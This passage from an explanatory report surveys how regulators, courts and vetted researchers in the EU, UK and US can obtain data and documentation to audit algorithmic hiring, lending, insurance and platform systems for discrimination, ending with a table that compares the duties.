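Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to check the accuracy and fairness of the algorithms that managed its riders. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million for unlawfully using riders' data.

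In these cases, the authorities gained extensive access to the systems' internals, but only after the systems had affected thousands of people. They were also enforcing data protection law, under which an investigation can end with a fine for unlawful processing without anyone measuring a parity gap. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher therefore reasonably doubt whether data protection authorities have the resources for bias audits.

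Equality bodies should soon be better able to investigate for themselves. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to give them effective access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put this into national law. Unlike the AI Act, the directive is not limited to high-risk systems.

### The British audit of recruitment tools

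Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. These audits were closer to routine inspections, and the regulator published the results in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names or other details. Some suppliers used these inferences to check for bias, but the regulator considered them too inaccurate for that purpose. It also warned suppliers that being "better than random" was not enough to show a tool was fair.

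The regulator made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them. New York's law achieved less in its first months. The British auditors could also see product features, such as the filters, that would not appear in a table of impact ratios.

But the companies had agreed to the audits, so they may have been more careful than average. The regulator has compulsory powers but didn't need them here. The published report gives no selection rates by group and doesn't link its findings to named products, so a rejected candidate could not use it to find out whether a particular tool had treated her group worse.

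In June 2025 the regulator made automated recruitment a priority in its strategy for AI and biometrics. That month Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions but kept safeguards such as the right to human intervention. The Act also provides for the regulator to make a company commission a report from an approved expert. That could give an outside auditor access the company would otherwise refuse, and the company would pay for the work.

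### Researchers and very large platforms

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission and national regulators can demand internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can also demand an explanation of how these companies' algorithms are designed and tested.

Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or security, but must propose an alternative.

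This could settle part of the argument about Facebook's job adverts. Global Witness was able to see what share of an advert's audience were women. Vetted researchers could ask how many women and men were eligible to see it, how the system predicted their interest, and whether women who had shown an interest in mechanics' jobs still saw fewer adverts.

Researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The Commission has so far mainly enforced a narrower right to data that are already public. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Platforms that resist sharing public data will probably resist requests for internal data too.

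This scheme does not cover lenders, employers or benefit agencies, so a university team would have no comparable right to the invented lender's records.

### When secrecy counts against the organisation

A legal system can also let an organisation keep its secrets but make it bear the consequences in court, as the Court of Justice did in *Danfoss* (C-109/88) in 1989.

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for things such as flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew their total pay but could not tell how much each criterion had contributed. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women.

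The Court held that if a pay system totally lacked transparency, and a woman showed that women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay practice was not discriminatory. The union didn't have to find out how the pay supplements worked. The Court reasoned that without this rule, women would have had no effective way of enforcing equal pay.

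In *Meister* (C-415/10), decided in 2012, the claimant had no figures. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin born in 1961, applied twice to a German company for jobs whose requirements she appeared to meet. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else, or on what grounds.

The Court of Justice held that the job applicant had no right to the information she wanted, but that a company's refusal to give any information could be one of the facts that lead a court to presume discrimination. The German court also had to consider that the company had not interviewed her even though it did not dispute her expertise. In 2013 Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim because the facts were not enough to presume discrimination.

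### Does this reasoning reach AI decisions?

Neither judgment depends on whether a person or a computer applies the criteria. The EU's rules on the burden of proof now extend beyond pay, and in cases of ethnic discrimination they cover services such as loans. A refused applicant who knew the invented lender's four approval counts would be in much the same position as the Danish union, and the lender would probably have to prove that its secret formula did not discriminate.

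She would have difficulty getting the four numbers. A union can ask its members what they earn, but borrowers have no union, and *Meister* gives them no right to the data. The lender could also argue that its scoring doesn't "totally" lack transparency, because it tells each applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision. A court might reject that argument, since the Danish workers in *Danfoss* also knew the criteria but not their effects. But the more a company explains individual decisions, the harder it is to rely on *Danfoss*, even if the explanations leave out the postcode.

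A court in Bologna applied similar reasoning to an algorithm in December 2020. The food delivery company Deliveroo ranked riders partly by how often they missed shifts they had booked, and higher-ranked riders could choose their shifts first. Three unions argued that this penalised riders for striking. They had some evidence, since they knew that the system treated a strike like any other absence. Deliveroo did not show how the ranking worked, and the court observed that this ruled out a closer examination. The court found indirect discrimination and awarded €50,000.

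An organisation can also rebut the presumption by producing records. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that exam software had trouble detecting her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed indirect discrimination, relying on her experience and on research showing that face detection often works worse for people with darker skin. Because the burden of proof had shifted to the university, it then produced log data from her exams that she could not have obtained herself. In October 2023 the Institute accepted that this evidence rebutted the presumption.

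Legislation can make the consequence of not disclosing more certain. Under the EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, an employer that has not met its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate over pay, even if the worker has not established facts that suggest discrimination. The only exception is for breaches that were clearly unintentional and minor. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law.

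The European Commission proposed something similar for AI in 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system in claims for damages. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so applicants for loans and jobs still depend on the less certain reasoning in *Danfoss* and *Meister*.

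### What American law requires

No general federal law requires private companies to document their AI systems or test them for bias. The nearest equivalent is in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, under which employers with more than 100 workers should keep records showing, for each job, whether their selection process has an adverse impact. They should check this at least once a year for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of their own workforce.

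These records could avoid the pooling that hides disparities in New York's published audits. But they stay with the employer, and the guidelines may soon disappear. Federal enforcement has already weakened. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact, though workers can still sue.

In lending, federal law still prohibits intentional discrimination and requires lenders to explain refusals and file mortgage reports. Lenders generally have to keep application records for 25 months, so investigators have records to examine. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a year to introduce testing and impact assessments for AI they rely on in decisions that significantly affect people.

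Some states go further:

- **Illinois.** An employment law in effect since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must tell workers that they use AI but need not test it.
- **California.** Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested a system for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. An employer that never tested has a weaker defence, which gives it a reason to test without strictly requiring it.
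- **Colorado.** Life, health and car insurers that use algorithms or outside consumer data need a system for detecting unfair racial discrimination. They report on it to the state's insurance regulator.
- **New York.** Guidance from 2024 tells insurers how to test underwriting and pricing. They should look for a disproportionate effect on a protected group, then ask whether there is a lawful and fair explanation, and finally search for a less discriminatory alternative. They should document the work and give it to the state regulator on request.

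New York's insurance guidance comes closest to covering everything a bias auditor might want to know, though it is not a statute. The insurer runs the tests, so the regulator still has to check whether the insurer looked hard enough for a less discriminatory alternative.

State attorneys general can also obtain internal material through investigations. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test for such effects. A rejected applicant could hardly have shown this from her own letter alone. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and keep records of its fair-lending work.

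Two more sets of state rules, Colorado's replacement AI law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions, start on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in October and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked that companies get at least a year after the final rules to comply. Enforcement aimed at intentional violations would also do little about a postcode weight set by a computer rather than a person.

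### The duties compared

The table covers the main duties in this section and, for comparison, some that appeared earlier. The last column shows which audit questions each duty can help answer: whether there is a disparity, what causes it, whether the organisation can justify it, and whether a less harmful alternative exists.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Who receives what | Questions it helps answer |
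|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: documentation and data access | Main duties start 2 December 2027 for lending, hiring and benefits | A national authority gets design records, tests and datasets, and source code as a last resort | All four, if the data include group labels and outcomes |
| AI Act: instructions for use | Starts 2 December 2027 | Organisations that use the system, and the public through a database, get accuracy figures, sometimes by group | Disparity, in part |
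| AI Act: impact assessment | Starts 2 December 2027 | The authority gets the results, and the public gets summaries from public bodies | None directly, but it identifies groups at risk |
| AI Act: requests by equality bodies | Formally in force, with little to request yet | Equality bodies get documentation and can ask for a technical test | Disparity and cause |
| GDPR: investigations | In force | A data protection authority gets any information it needs for its tasks | Potentially all four |
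| GDPR: right to an explanation | In force | The affected person gets the logic behind one automated decision | Cause, in her own case |
| Digital Services Act | In force for very large platforms | Regulators and vetted researchers get internal data | Disparity and cause |
| *Danfoss* and *Meister* | In force | A court gets whatever evidence the organisation offers in its defence | Cause, justification and sometimes alternatives |
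| US hiring guidelines | In force, but may be rescinded | Employers keep adverse-impact records for each job, which regulators can request | Disparity |
| US mortgage reporting | In force | The government gets detailed records, and the public gets a reduced version | Disparity and part of the cause |
| New York City hiring law | In force | The public gets impact ratios, often pooled | Disparity, in part |
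| Illinois employment law | In force | Workers get notice that the employer uses AI | None directly |
| California employment rules | In force | Employers keep data, and courts can consider their bias tests | Disparity and justification |
| Colorado insurance rules | In force | The insurance regulator gets reports on governance and testing | Disparity |
| New York insurance guidance | In effect, but not a statute | The insurance regulator gets test records on request | All four |
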